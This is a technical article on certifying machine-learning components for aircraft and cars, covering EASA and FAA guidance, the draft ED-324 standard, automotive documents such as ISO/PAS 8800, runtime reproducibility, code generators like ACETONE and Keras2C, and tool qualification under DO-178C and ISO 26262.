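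EASA would relax the rule for less critical applications and allow some data to appear in both the training and test sets. A small, known overlap does limited damage. If 10% of the test images also appeared in training, and the model has learned all of those perfectly but misreads 5% of new images, the test will show an error rate of 4.5%. The near-duplicate frames that end up in both sets when video is split carelessly are a bigger danger because nobody has counted them.

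### Training and the first verification

EASA sets few conditions on training. The developer must identify the hardware and software used for it, but has to qualify them only to claim credit for them, for instance by arguing that the training process reliably produces a safe model. The preferred approach is to rely on the training environment as little as possible and concentrate on the resulting frozen model. This is sensible because a frozen model can be tested however it was produced, but it makes the quality of the test data even more important.

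Cima and colleagues want the team to keep the test set out of training and model selection. The developer must also quantify how far performance on new data may fall short, using statistical bounds or further testing.

The list of failures may be more useful to safety engineers than an overall score, such as a 3% miss rate. If most of the missed aircraft are small and in front of clouds, engineers can ask how often that happens, whether the pilot would notice, and whether to restrict the system's use.

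EASA also requires explainability, which it divides by audience. Engineers and investigators need technical information about how the model reached its output, while a pilot needs a brief explanation at the right moment. One technique is a heatmap, which colours the parts of an image that influenced the result. A heatmap might usefully show that the model recognises aircraft by their vapour trails, but it can't establish that the model will recognise the next aircraft. Where insight into the model is incomplete, EASA expects other safety measures to deal with the remaining risk.

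### Checking again on the aircraft's computer

The model that runs on the aircraft differs slightly from the one that was trained, so EASA requires developers to document each step in converting the trained model for the aircraft's computer and show that the step has not degraded the model. They then measure accuracy again on the target hardware, along with execution time and memory use.

Checking the model alone would still miss some errors. For example, if a team trains a model on images that store red before blue, but the aircraft's camera software delivers blue before red, the model receives pictures with the wrong colours even if its parameters and code are correct. For this reason, EASA and the standards committees assess a "machine learning constituent", which consists of one or more models and the processing of their inputs and outputs. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, engineers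 have to check that the implementation is faithful to the trained model after its hardware and software items are integrated, because examining the items separately cannot establish this.

Learning assurance only partly replaces the chain from requirement to code. An assessor can trace a deployed model back to its data and the data to a stated operating condition, and can find conditions that have no data. But the assessor can't search the model for behaviour that no requirement calls for.

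In ordinary software, a wrong output on a permitted input is normally a defect to be fixed, but a trained component that misses 2% of aircraft may be fully compliant.

### EASA's papers and proposed rules

EASA published Issue 2 of its Concept Paper in March 2024. It covers AI Levels 1 and 2, supervised learning (from examples labelled with the right answers), unsupervised learning, and models that are frozen at the time of approval. The proposed Issue 3, dated 3 June 2026, adds reinforcement learning (by trial and error), symbolic AI and Level 3. EASA (2026) took comments on it until 12 August and calls it the last concept paper planned under its current roadmap.

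An EASA concept paper is not law, but EASA can turn its objectives into special conditions for an applicant on an individual project. Even in those projects, Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept only applications without trained components at assurance level A or B.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned summary of the proposed Issue 3, reports that an applicant who demonstrates a net safety benefit could have the required assurance level reduced by one, though never for the most catastrophic failure conditions. Safety assessments normally consider what happens when a system fails and give no credit for accidents it prevents. The change is attractive for systems such as a collision warning in a small aircraft that would otherwise have none. But an applicant trying to demonstrate a benefit for rare accidents would face the same shortage of data as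 one trying to demonstrate safety.

Binding rules are being developed separately. On 10 November 2025 EASA issued NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment with detailed specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that comments closed in March and that EASA had still not responded to them in September. The proposal is generic, and a second one is meant to build the framework into the rules for particular fields, such as aircraft design and air traffic control. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* says EASA planned the second proposal for 2026, but it had not appeared by the time of Ryan's report.

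### ED-324, still a draft

Industry's counterpart to DO-178C for trained components is a joint standard, numbered ED-324 at EUROCAE and ARP6983 at SAE International. The committee has existed since 2019. Its slides for an August 2025 FAA meeting, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), mention about 1,800 comments from SAE's first ballot and a publication target of June 2026. The target has since moved to 31 December 2026, and as of early December EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft. Supporting information and worked use cases should follow in mid-2027, so the first users may have to interpret the standard without them.

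The delay matters to EASA, which wanted the standard in time to support its new rules. The first edition will also be narrower than EASA's own guidance. It will cover only supervised models that do not change in service, and it will leave out human factors and information security. It will apply only up to Level C, so developers cannot use it for a component that the hazard assessment places at Level A or B. The committee plans to cover more techniques, including reinforcement learning, in a second edition.

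The committee presents the ceiling as a precaution against a new technology. The ceiling is also close to the point where testing stops being practical. Aviation guidance allows a major failure condition, which leads to Level C, about 10⁻⁵ times per flight hour. Demonstrating this rate under the zero-failure rule takes about 300,000 flight hours, which Rushby's fleet of 100 aircraft flies in a year. Level B corresponds to 10⁻⁷ per hour, which the same fleet would need a century to demonstrate. Operating experience can therefore provide some support for learning assurance at Levels C and D within a reasonable time. At Levels A and B, the argument would have to rest almost entirely on the learning assurance process, and the committee has not agreed on how it could.

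### The FAA's objection

The FAA takes part in the committee's work but has objected that the draft concentrates on how people develop a model and too little on evaluating the deployed one. At meetings with industry it has described six characteristics for which applicants should write requirements and supply evidence:

- precision, or how closely the outputs match those in the data
- behaviour inside and outside the ODD
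- expected error on new inputs
- statistical confidence in the output
- sensitivity, or how much the output changes when an input changes slightly
- completeness of the data over the range of valid inputs

For a network that recommends cruising altitudes, a sensitivity requirement might be that adding one suitcase never changes the recommendation by thousands of feet. An engineer can test this, and for a small network perhaps prove it, without knowing how the network was trained. The definition of "unintended behavior" is awkward, though. As Bezzecchi and colleagues report it, the term means the output for inputs outside the ODD, so a confident mistake inside the ODD would count only as error.

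The objection is fair. Process evidence never measured the failure rate of ordinary software either, but reviewers could at least read the code. With a network, they have the records and the test results, and a bad model can have good records. Yet the FAA's characteristics depend on process more than the objection implies. An expected error of 1% means little if the test images were in the training set, and nobody could tell that from the deployed file. EASA also requires tests of the deployed model. The disagreement seems to be about emphasis, although an applicant who has to prepare two sets of evidence will still find it expensive.

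### The Collins network

EASA started with guidance, while the FAA has preferred to start with applications. The FAA's 2024 roadmap keeps existing methods wherever they work, begins with low-criticality uses, and distinguishes "learned" AI, which is frozen, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. When a project raises a new question, the FAA and the applicant settle it in an issue paper, which records the agreed way to show compliance.

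The best-documented case is Recommended Cruise Level, an altitude function in which Collins Aerospace replaced a slower algorithm with a compact neural network. Kyle Ford, a Collins engineer, told a conference in 2025 that the purpose was "to test the certification path itself".

Collins chose the function because little could go wrong. The network only makes recommendations, and the pilot decides whether to follow them, so it is at Level D. The network's weights are also frozen.

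Collins began with a white paper for the FAA that described the network's design, intended use and operational design domain. It explained where the training data came from, how the engineers selected and prepared them, and which training tools and settings they used. It also gave test results to show that the trained network met its accuracy and reliability requirements. The FAA did not lower its demands on the grounds that the network was only a small part of a larger system.

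Ford says that Collins worked with the FAA for over a year. They agreed on how these new kinds of evidence could satisfy the existing rules, and the FAA approved an issue paper (project number SP06883WI-Q) that applies to several of its technical standards for equipment.

This was a real but limited advance. The issue paper settles which evidence the FAA will accept for this network, but it does not approve any equipment. Neither Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, nor Evans reports that the FAA has since done so. The function is also about as easy as a neural network can get, because the old algorithm supplies the right answers and Level D requires so little. A system that detects aircraft by camera has no such algorithm. The form of the agreement should carry over, since the next applicant knows what kind of white paper the FAA found sufficient at Level D.

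### What has followed

EASA has used the same kind of case-by-case instrument with several manufacturers, and Bezzecchi and colleagues expected its first formal approvals by the end of 2025. There is little public sign of them. When EASA (2026) described its approach to the aviation authorities of Asia and the Pacific in September, its list of recent results contained guidance papers, the proposed rules and research projects, but no approved product. The list was mainly of documents, so it doesn't rule out an approval, but a first approval would have been an obvious thing to mention to other regulators.

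Many prototypes exist. The air taxi developer Joby Aviation uses machine learning in its autonomy software for navigation without GPS, obstacle detection and terrain awareness. A Joby engineer told the conference that a test aircraft had stopped by itself for an unexpected object on a taxiway. EASA invited ten AI systems, including a cockpit assistant, to compete for medals at its conference in Cologne in September 2026, with the audience voting. A system can be demonstrated or win a medal without being found to meet the requirements for service.

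### Cars and general industry

Carmakers already have a published document of this kind, ISO/PAS 8800. General industry has the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, and its successor, TS 22440, is meant to set requirements. Developers can also build a safety case using AMLAS, a University of York method, or UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products. The ED-324 committee drew on both.

| Document | Scope | Force | Status |
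|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in safety-related systems of road vehicles | Voluntary | Published in December 2024 as a provisional type of ISO document |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI and functional safety in any industry | Information only, no requirements | Published in January 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | The same field, with requirements, guidance and examples in three parts | Voluntary | Still in draft in 2025 |
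| AMLAS | Safety argument for a machine-learning component | Free guidance | Published in 2021 |
| UL 4600 | Safety case for a whole autonomous product, mainly vehicles | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it | First edition 2020, third edition 2023 |

ISO/PAS 8800 works alongside two other car standards, ISO 26262 for malfunctions and ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies. The developer derives the AI component's safety requirements from those of the vehicle, specifies and checks the data sets, tests the component, analyses the causes of its errors and monitors it after release. The developer then uses all this to argue that the component is safe enough. Much of this process resembles EASA's.

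The biggest difference is that ISO/PAS 8800 has no counterpart to the Level C ceiling. A carmaker can apply it to a function with the highest grade, ASIL D, such as emergency braking. The carmaker also chooses and justifies what error rate is acceptable. This flexibility is useful in an industry that already sells cars with trained perception, but two companies could both follow the document and accept quite different error rates.

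TR 5469 is most helpful for deciding whether using AI creates a problem at all. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for Class I, Class II needs additional methods that are already available, and no adequate methods are known for Class III. A small decision tree that an engineer can read might belong in Class I, while a perception network would be in Class II at best. The report also considers how the AI is used. A network that operates a brake matters more than one that helps engineers during development, and a network that is fully separated from the safety function may not matter at all.

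AMLAS takes the developer through six stages: defining the component's role in the system, writing its safety requirements, managing the data, training, verifying and deploying. Each stage comes with a template for part of the safety argument. The template for data, for example, breaks the claim that the data are adequate into specific claims about relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance, each of which needs evidence. A critic can then see which claim a weak piece of evidence was supposed to support, which is harder with a list of completed tasks. But the argument starts from the safety requirements that the wider system's engineers assign to the component, so even a flawless AMLAS argument will not cover a hazard they have overlooked.

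UL 4600 covers the whole product, including sensors, maintenance, the people nearby and what the company does after an incident. Most of it lists topics the safety case must address, with examples of hazards other developers have missed. It also requires independent assessment and measures to detect errors in the safety argument after release. It does not prescribe a road test or a maximum crash rate. A robotaxi company could meet UL 4600 with a well-supported case for an unambitious safety target, so anyone relying on its claim of conformity would still need to check the target.

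## Why research runtimes are usually not certified

Whichever of these documents a developer follows, the trained model needs a runtime to run on the product's own computer. Several excellent runtimes are free to download, but their developers wrote them for research and internet services, and hardly any come with the evidence an assessor would ask for. Most of the gaps exist because the developers favoured speed and convenience. Timing on modern processors is a harder problem, and the obstacle is partly technical.

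### From the model file to the answer

When a camera passes an image to a runway detector, the runtime has already opened the model file, which contains the parameters and a graph that lists the operations and shows how data flows between them. The runtime has probably also optimised the graph, for example by replacing two operations that multiply every number by 2 and then by 3 with a single operation that multiplies by 6. For each remaining operation, the runtime calls a routine from an operator library. A driver then sends the work to an accelerator, usually a graphics processor (GPU), which does the arithmetic.

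| Step | What a certified runtime has to show |
|---|---|
| Model file | The file is the approved version, it is undamaged, and every operation in it has exactly one meaning |
| Graph optimisation | Each change keeps the outputs within a stated tolerance, and none happens for the first time in service |
| Operator library | Each routine has requirements, tests and structural coverage, uses a known amount of memory, and repeats its results |
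| Driver | The same evidence as for the library, plus a fixed schedule and defined behaviour when something fails |
| Processor | The calculation finishes within a worst-case execution time (WCET), even when other programs use the same memory |

At every step, the developer also has to fix the version and keep a list of its known defects.

Code coverage matters for a general runtime because the runtime contains code for many operations and options that a given network never uses. Under DO-178C, the developer would have to remove this code or show that it cannot run by accident. Coverage may be pointless for code written for a single network, because one input can run nearly all of it.

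Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti (2023) explain in *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* that aviation requires predictable timing, so the developer must decide in advance which processor does what, where each result goes in memory, and in which order the operations run. A person must also be able to trace the code back to the trained model.

### Built for speed

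Ordinary runtimes make these decisions while the program is running. According to Gauffriau and colleagues, most are interpreters that accept almost any model and distribute its operations among whatever accelerators they find. They may also alter the model slightly, and they give users little information about what happened inside. Perotto, Fernandes Pires and colleagues, in *Thinking the Certification Process of Embedded ML-Based Aeronautical Components Using AIDGE*, consider this lack of visibility the most restrictive problem with TensorFlow and PyTorch, the two best-known frameworks. The frameworks' own code is open, but the extra modules that deploy a model on the target hardware are proprietary or opaque.

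PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026) states that "completely reproducible results are not guaranteed" across releases or platforms. One optional setting times several convolution routines and keeps the fastest. Because the timings vary a little, it may pick a different routine on the next run, even on the same machine. PyTorch also requests memory as it runs. A programmer can create an array that contains whatever was in that memory before, and the documentation warns that there is "nothing to actually prevent" invalid code from using those values.

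PyTorch can also compile code on the fly, turning Python functions into GPU routines while the program runs. An assessor can't inspect these routines beforehand because they don't exist yet. In the notes for version 2.9, its developers warned that certain user-written operators "may now return silently incorrect results" when compiled. These operators had broken a documented rule, so the developers did not count the change as a bug. This is reasonable for a research tool, but a certified project would have to run the check that the developers provide for this rule and keep the result as evidence.

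The amount of code is itself a problem. PyTorch 2.6 has about 1.28 million lines of Python and 0.90 million of C++, according to *apache_python.txt*, a page in the source archive of the Linux distribution Debian. Debian also lists code in it from other projects, including the LLVM compiler and the Boost library. The code also changes quickly. Version 2.13 has 3,328 changes by 526 people since version 2.12, according to the PyTorch Korea User Group's *PyTorch 2.13 출시 공지* (2026).

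In 2026, PyTorch moved from a release every quarter to one every two months. The schedule for version 2.14 allowed only about three weeks between splitting off the release version and publishing it (PyTorch, 2026). At this pace, there would be about 200 releases during the life of an aircraft type that stays in service for 33 years. The aircraft's manufacturer could keep one version throughout, but would soon have to find and fix its faults without much outside help.

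Language model servers prioritize speed even more because they handle many users at once. vLLM, one of the most popular, does not guarantee reproducible results by default "for the sake of performance", according to its *Reproducibility* page. Even with the right settings, it guarantees them only on the same hardware and vLLM version.

All these projects disclaim warranty. PyTorch's contributors provide it "AS IS", according to the copy of its licence hosted by the Android Open Source Project. Microsoft's ONNX Runtime uses the MIT licence, which provides the software "without warranty of any kind", and the Apache licence of vLLM and TensorFlow has nearly the same wording. Such a clause only limits what users can claim from the authors. Like a "research use" notice, it does not stop a manufacturer from using the software in its own product, and an assessor will ask for evidence, not a warranty.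 Even ACETONE, a code generator designed for certified aircraft software, is licensed without warranty.

### The order of addition

Runtimes can produce different results for the same calculation partly because computers round, so the order of operations can change the result. For example, 32-bit floating-point numbers near 100,000,000 (10⁸) are 8 apart, so (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ gives 0, while (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 gives 1. In exact arithmetic, both are 1.

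A neuron may add up thousands of products, and a GPU speeds this up by splitting the sum among many arithmetic units. Suppose the products are 10⁸, 1, −10⁸ and 1, whose exact sum is 2.

| How the computer adds | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One after another | ((10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸) + 1 | 1 |
| Two units, each taking neighbouring numbers | (10⁸ + 1) + (−10⁸ + 1) | 0 |
| Two units, each taking every other number | (10⁸ − 10⁸) + (1 + 1) | 2 |

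A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and picks each one by its score. If two tokens have almost equal scores, even the tiny differences in real networks can change which one the model picks, and the text that follows can change too.

The division of the sum often depends on batch size, which is the number of requests that the server processes together. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server at that moment. In LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the developers of the server SGLang discuss varying batch sizes as the largest source of differing results. These differences remain at temperature 0, the setting at which the model always takes the token with the highest score. (SGLang has the same licence as vLLM.)

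Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, measured the effect in 2025. It gave the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to a model with 235 billion parameters 1,000 times, at temperature 0, and got 80 different answers. The most common one appeared 78 times. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens and began to diverge at the 103rd. The company then replaced the routines with versions that always add numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were the same.

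The server projects soon adopted this remedy. An earlier version of vLLM's *Reproducibility* page called deterministic scheduling "almost impossible" for a live server. The current version describes a batch-invariant mode in which scheduling does not affect the output. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* page says this mode may be slower and does not yet work for some models of unusual sizes when they are spread over several GPUs.

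A car that processes one image at a time always has the same batch size, so it mostly avoids variation caused by changes in batch size. Repeatability has limited value as safety evidence because a repeatable runtime also repeats its wrong answers, but it lets engineers reproduce a failure and know from a laboratory test what the same input will do in service.

### Runtimes for agents

An agent runtime assembles a prompt from instructions, the conversation so far and the results of earlier actions, and sends it to a language model. If the reply includes a request to use a tool, such as a web search or a command on another computer, the runtime carries out the request, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. This repeats until a reply includes no tool request or the runtime reaches a limit.

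The loop is ordinary code, so engineers could write requirements for it, test it, and bound its running time. If they allow 20 calls to the model, with at most 30 seconds for each call and 10 seconds for each tool, every task ends within about 13 minutes. But these requirements only determine how the runtime handles the model's requests, not which requests the model makes. With 10 tools and 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences of tools, not counting the text sent to each tool. Nobody has specified which of these sequences are right for a given task.

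The prompt also works as part of the program, so a web page that the agent reads in one step can change what the agent does in the next. The agent's behaviour can therefore change even if the developer freezes the model, the runtime and the instructions. The tools can change too, for instance when another company updates a search service.

Developers can remove much of an agent's freedom by fixing its instructions, allowing only a few tools, and having conventional code check each request before it runs. The more they do this, the more the agent resembles an ordinary program that calls a model at set points. Such a program is easier to certify but less useful as an agent.

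### Using a runtime that already exists

A manufacturer does not always have to write a new runtime, because the main standards have rules for software that someone else developed for another purpose. DO-178C, the strictest, requires existing software to satisfy the same objectives as new software, though the developer may reconstruct missing requirements from the code or ask for credit for the software's service history. ISO 26262 lets a carmaker qualify an existing software component by specifying what it does, testing it under normal and abnormal conditions, and listing its known errors. At ASIL D, the carmaker also has to measure how much of the code the tests cover.

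The medical software standard, IEC 62304, requires less. Its term for such a component is SOUP ("software of unknown provenance"). For the two higher safety classes, the manufacturer states what it needs from the component, checks the published defects for any that could matter, and includes the component in its risk analysis. The manufacturer also records the exact version. A company could use PyTorch or ONNX Runtime in a medical device this way. The runtime would still have no certificate, but it would be part of a product that an authority had accepted.

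Reconstructing the evidence for a whole framework would take a great deal of work. If an engineer could write requirements and tests for ten lines of code a day, PyTorch's 900,000 lines of C++ would take about 400 person-years, and the result would apply to only one release. A sensible manufacturer would extract only the routines it needs.

PyTorch's wide use is weak evidence if offered as a service history instead. If 10,000 computers ran one release continuously for two months, they would accumulate about 14.6 million hours. Under the zero-failure rule, this would support a failure rate of about 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, but only if every failure would have been noticed. Users notice crashes but rarely notice slightly wrong numbers. Most of these computers would also be running different networks on different hardware from the system being certified.

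### Generating a small program

The alternative is to keep the framework off the aircraft. A code generator reads the trained model and writes a C program that can run only that model. The program has fixed loop bounds, fixed array sizes and no interpreter, so an engineer can read it and a timing tool can analyse it.

Such a tool finds the WCET by mapping every path through the program, multiplying the time for each loop by its maximum number of repetitions, and taking the slowest path. Pearce, Yang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* why this fails for TensorFlow Lite, a version of TensorFlow for small devices. TensorFlow Lite relies on an operating system and on a runtime that cleans up memory in the background, and the tool cannot predict when either will interrupt the program. Pearce and colleagues see "no fundamental reason" for neural networks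 to be so hard to time, since a simple network is only a long sequence of multiplications and additions.

Keras2C's developers tested the code generator on a network that steers a model racing car. The car moves at up to 2.4 metres per second and needs a steering command every 100 milliseconds, or every 24 centimetres at top speed. With fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of digits after the point, a timing-analysis tool proved that the network always finishes within 82.83 milliseconds on a slow processor designed for predictable timing. With ordinary floating-point numbers, the proven bound was 3,235 milliseconds, largely because the tool cannot accurately predict how long floating-point calculations take on that processor.

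Pearce and colleagues also ran the generated code and TensorFlow Lite a million times each on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap small computer.

| Network | TensorFlow Lite, average | TensorFlow Lite, slowest run | Keras2C, average | Keras2C, slowest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR (9 connections) | 0.027 ms | 15.10 ms | 0.0023 ms | 0.06 ms |
| Racing car (24,320 connections) | 0.096 ms | 2.269 ms | 0.98 ms | 1.401 ms |

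For the racing car, TensorFlow Lite is ten times faster on average than the generated code, but its slowest run is slower. A phone maker would choose TensorFlow Lite for its average speed, while an aircraft maker would choose the generated code because its slowest run is faster. These are the slowest runs observed, not proven bounds, so another million runs could include a slower one.

ACETONE applies the same approach to aviation. ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory, develops it with Airbus and academic partners. De Albuquerque Silva, Carle and colleagues (*ACETONE*, 2022) designed it to produce C code that preserves the meaning of the trained model and whose timing a tool can analyse. ACETONE writes separate code for each layer, so a reviewer can match the code to the model. ONERA's *ACETONE* page includes scripts that compare the generated program with the original model on 1,000 test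 inputs. The generator could introduce errors, so a developer has to check its output or qualify the generator as a tool.

### Several cores and graphics processors

In *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures*, Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues (2026) tried to speed up the generated code by dividing it among four processor cores. Their test network is based on GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014. The timing tool's bound fell by only 8%, from 2.90 × 10¹⁰ cycles on one core to 2.68 × 10¹⁰ on four. Two early layers account for 83% of the time, and in this network they have to run one after the other. In the part that the cores could share, the bound fell by 46%.

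In measurements on a real four-core chip, the program was again 8% faster overall, but the shared part gained only 31%, probably because cores had to wait for one another before passing on data. The timing tool did not support this chip, so the bounds are for a simpler processor and can't be compared directly with the measurements.

Cores that share a memory also slow each other down. When all four cores read the input at the same time, that step took far longer than on one core. In another step, one of the ten measurements was much higher than the other nine. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues did not analyse this interference but added a margin to every bound, so the bounds hold only if the margin is large enough.

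Aviation authorities require an applicant who uses several cores at once to identify how the cores can interfere with each other and to show that the software still meets its deadlines. Many avionics suppliers therefore used to switch off all cores but one. ASDNews' *Collins Aerospace Receives First-Ever FAA Approval to Increase Cockpit Processing Power* reports that the first equipment the FAA approved with every processor core in use was a cockpit display, announced in September 2024. Multi-core processors had been standard in personal computers for well over a decade by then.

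GPUs are even harder to certify. They have thousands of arithmetic units, their manufacturers publish few details of how the chips schedule work, and the fastest operator libraries are often closed-source. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues write that the aeronautical sector is not yet ready for dedicated accelerators.

An open accelerator avoids some of the secrecy. In *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator*, Faure-Gignoux, Delmas and colleagues (2025) used a design for programmable chips, which are already common in aircraft. The design's compiler, TVM, transforms a model so heavily that engineers struggle to trace the result, and the TVM project had stopped supporting the accelerator. The team therefore wrote a simpler compiler whose intermediate steps a person can inspect. So far, they have used it to run LeNet-5, a small network for reading handwritten digits, in simulation.

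### One file, two meanings

A code generator can preserve a model's meaning only if the model file has a single meaning, and the usual formats don't guarantee that it does. A pooling layer, for example, shrinks an image by keeping the largest number in each small window. If the windows don't fit the image exactly, the framework pads the edge. Gauffriau and colleagues found that the Keras framework can automatically pad only the right and bottom, while PyTorch pads opposite sides equally.

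The placement of padding can change the output of a max-pooling layer, which keeps the largest number in each window. If the row is 1, 5, 4 and the windows are two numbers wide, padding only on the right gives the windows (1, 5) and (4, padding), so the output is 5 and 4. With padding on both sides, the first two windows are (padding, 1) and (5, 4), so the output is 1 and 5. A converter that overlooked this difference would produce a different network from the same parameters.

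ONNX, the most widely supported exchange format, leaves similar gaps. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025) write in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* that ONNX's definitions of operations sometimes lack critical details. ONNX also does not define what happens when a result is too large for its number format. In 2023, Gauffriau and colleagues preferred a rival format, NNEF, because its specification was clearer. Two years later, Valot and colleagues, including one researcher from the 2023 team, chose ONNX because so many tools support it.

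A working group called SONNX (Safe ONNX) is trying to repair the popular format instead of replacing it. According to Critical Software's *Dependable AI*, its members include Airbus, Thales, ONERA and Critical Software itself. The group is writing a restricted version of ONNX that gives each operation a precise mathematical definition. It is also writing a slow reference program, with a proof that the program follows those definitions, so that developers can test faster programs against it. DATE's *SONNX* page, for a 2026 conference talk, describes the results as initial. If the group succeeds, the file will be unambiguous, but developers will still need evidence for everything done with it afterwards.

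### Exact or close enough

The strictest form of semantic preservation is exact replication, where the deployed program gives the same result as the trained model, bit for bit. Engineers must copy every rounding step of the training framework, including the order of each sum and the way the compiler uses the processor. Valot and colleagues consider this very costly, and the work would apply to only one version of the framework.

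One proposal is instead to set a tolerance for the difference between the trained model's output and the deployed program's output. Let f be the true value, f₁ the trained model's output, and f₂ the deployed program's output. For any input, |f − f₂| ≤ |f − f₁| + |f₁ − f₂|, so the deployed program's error is at most the trained model's error plus the difference between their outputs. If the requirement allows an error of 1.0 and the trained model is never wrong by more than 0.55, the developer can allow a difference of about 0.44 (the published figures are rounded).

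For a network that estimates a helicopter's weight, Valot and colleagues derived a tolerance for each of eight measures of accuracy. The strictest was 0.008. They then ran the network in different number formats on 4,288 test samples.

| Number format | Largest difference from the trained model | Within 0.008? |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, on an embedded processor | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit integers | 0.0004 | Yes |
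| 16-bit floating point (FP16) | 0.003 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point (BF16) | 0.02 | No |
| 12-bit integers | 0.02 | No |

The 32-bit program on the embedded processor uses less than a ten-thousandth of the tolerance, so requiring identical bits would add almost nothing to safety here. But this result only covers the samples Valot and colleagues tested. They suggest that future work should prove that the limit holds or bound the probability of exceeding it. Tolerances are harder to set for a classifier, because a very small difference can change the answer when two classes have nearly equal scores.

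### What a supplier's certificate covers

Carmakers can also buy runtime software with safety evidence. BlackBerry's QNX operating system has a version certified to ASIL D. In 2022, the industry group Khronos published Vulkan SC, an interface for safety-critical GPU drivers. Developers using it compile their GPU programs beforehand and reserve the memory at the start. For its car computers, NVIDIA offers a restricted mode of its inference runtime, TensorRT, that supports only a listed set of layers and number formats. In January 2025, NVIDIA announced that DriveOS 6.0, the system software for these computers, would conform to ASIL D once the assessor TÜV SÜD released the certificate.

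These products show that much of the software between a model and a chip can be certified. Each certificate applies to particular versions, and only if the carmaker follows the supplier's safety manual, which may forbid many functions that researchers use every day. The certificate cannot include a WCET for the carmaker's network, since the supplier has never seen that network or the other programs that will share the chip. Like a chip's certificate, it does not cover the model's own errors.

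### Purpose, cost or technology

One view is that research runtimes lack certificates simply because nobody built them to be certified. The evidence supports this for small networks. Keras2C and ACETONE produce analysable code, and helicopter engineers have reproduced a model's results almost perfectly on an embedded processor. vLLM also now has a setting for a server feature that its developers once called almost impossible.

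The popular runtimes stay uncertified because of the cost. An open-source project would have to pay for requirements, tests and an assessor, and could not easily recover the money from people who download the software for free. By the time it had a certificate for one version, most of its users would have moved on to another. Veljanovska and Doran (2025) conclude in *Workflow for Safe-AI* that a safety project should use as few tools as possible, each with limited features.

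This view is much less convincing for large perception networks. At a billion cycles per second, the bound of 2.90 × 10¹⁰ cycles for the GoogLeNet-like network would be 29 seconds, while a current GPU can run such a network in a few milliseconds. More paperwork would not close this gap, because fast chips get their speed from shared memory and run-time scheduling, which make it hard to establish a tight worst-case bound. Until timing tools or chips improve, the developer of a large network has to rely on measured times with a safety margin, and on a timer that switches to a fallback if the answer is late.

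## Qualifying the tools, including AI that writes code

The aircraft carries the C program that a code generator such as ACETONE writes, but not the generator itself. Likewise, if a language model writes part of a brake controller, the car contains ordinary code and no model. People often confuse this case with that of a car that carries a trained model. An assessor needs evidence of how a model in the product behaves on inputs nobody has tried, but for code that a model helped to write, the developer can supply the usual requirements, traces, reviews and tests. The remaining issue is how far engineers may trust their tools, a question much older than AI.

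### When a tool needs qualification

According to Rapita Systems, a developer must qualify a tool that helps meet a DO-178C objective if nobody verifies the tool's output. DO-178C sorts tool uses by three criteria, according to how a tool error could do harm. The criterion and the software's level determine the tool qualification level, from TQL-1 (the strictest) to TQL-5. DO-330, which RTCA issued with DO-178C, contains the objectives for qualifying a tool.

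| What could go wrong | Example | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1: the tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error | Code generator | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2: the tool could miss an error, and the developer relies on its result to reduce other work | Proof tool whose results replace some tests | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
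| Criterion 3: the tool could miss an error, but replaces only the check that it automates | Checker for coding rules | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

TQL-1 requires evidence about as demanding as that for Level A software. At TQL-5, the developer mainly has to state what the tool must do in its intended use and show that it does so, without examining its internal design.

The criteria apply to how a project uses a tool, so the same tool may need qualification on one project and not on another. A team that reviews and tests everything a code generator writes does not have to qualify the generator. Similarly, aviation projects seldom qualify their compilers because engineers test the compiled program against its requirements and, at Level A, also examine any machine code that has no counterpart in the source.

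DO-178B put all verification tools in one category. Its successor, DO-178C, is stricter about tools that let a developer skip other work. For such a tool at Level A or B, the FAA asks for requalification under DO-330 even if the tool already qualified under DO-178B.

### Tool confidence in cars

Under ISO 26262, engineers instead start by asking whether a malfunction of the tool could introduce an error into the product or fail to detect one. The tool impact is TI1 if it couldn't and TI2 if it could. They then rate their confidence that something else in the process would prevent or reveal the malfunction. Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 essentials ensuring confidence in your software tools* gives the ratings as TD1 for high confidence, TD2 for medium and TD3 for everything else.

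| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool with a higher tool confidence level (TCL) needs more evidence. A TCL1 tool needs no qualification. Arm, a chip designer that also supplies compilers, generally puts a text editor at TCL1, a debugger at TCL2 and a compiler at TCL3.

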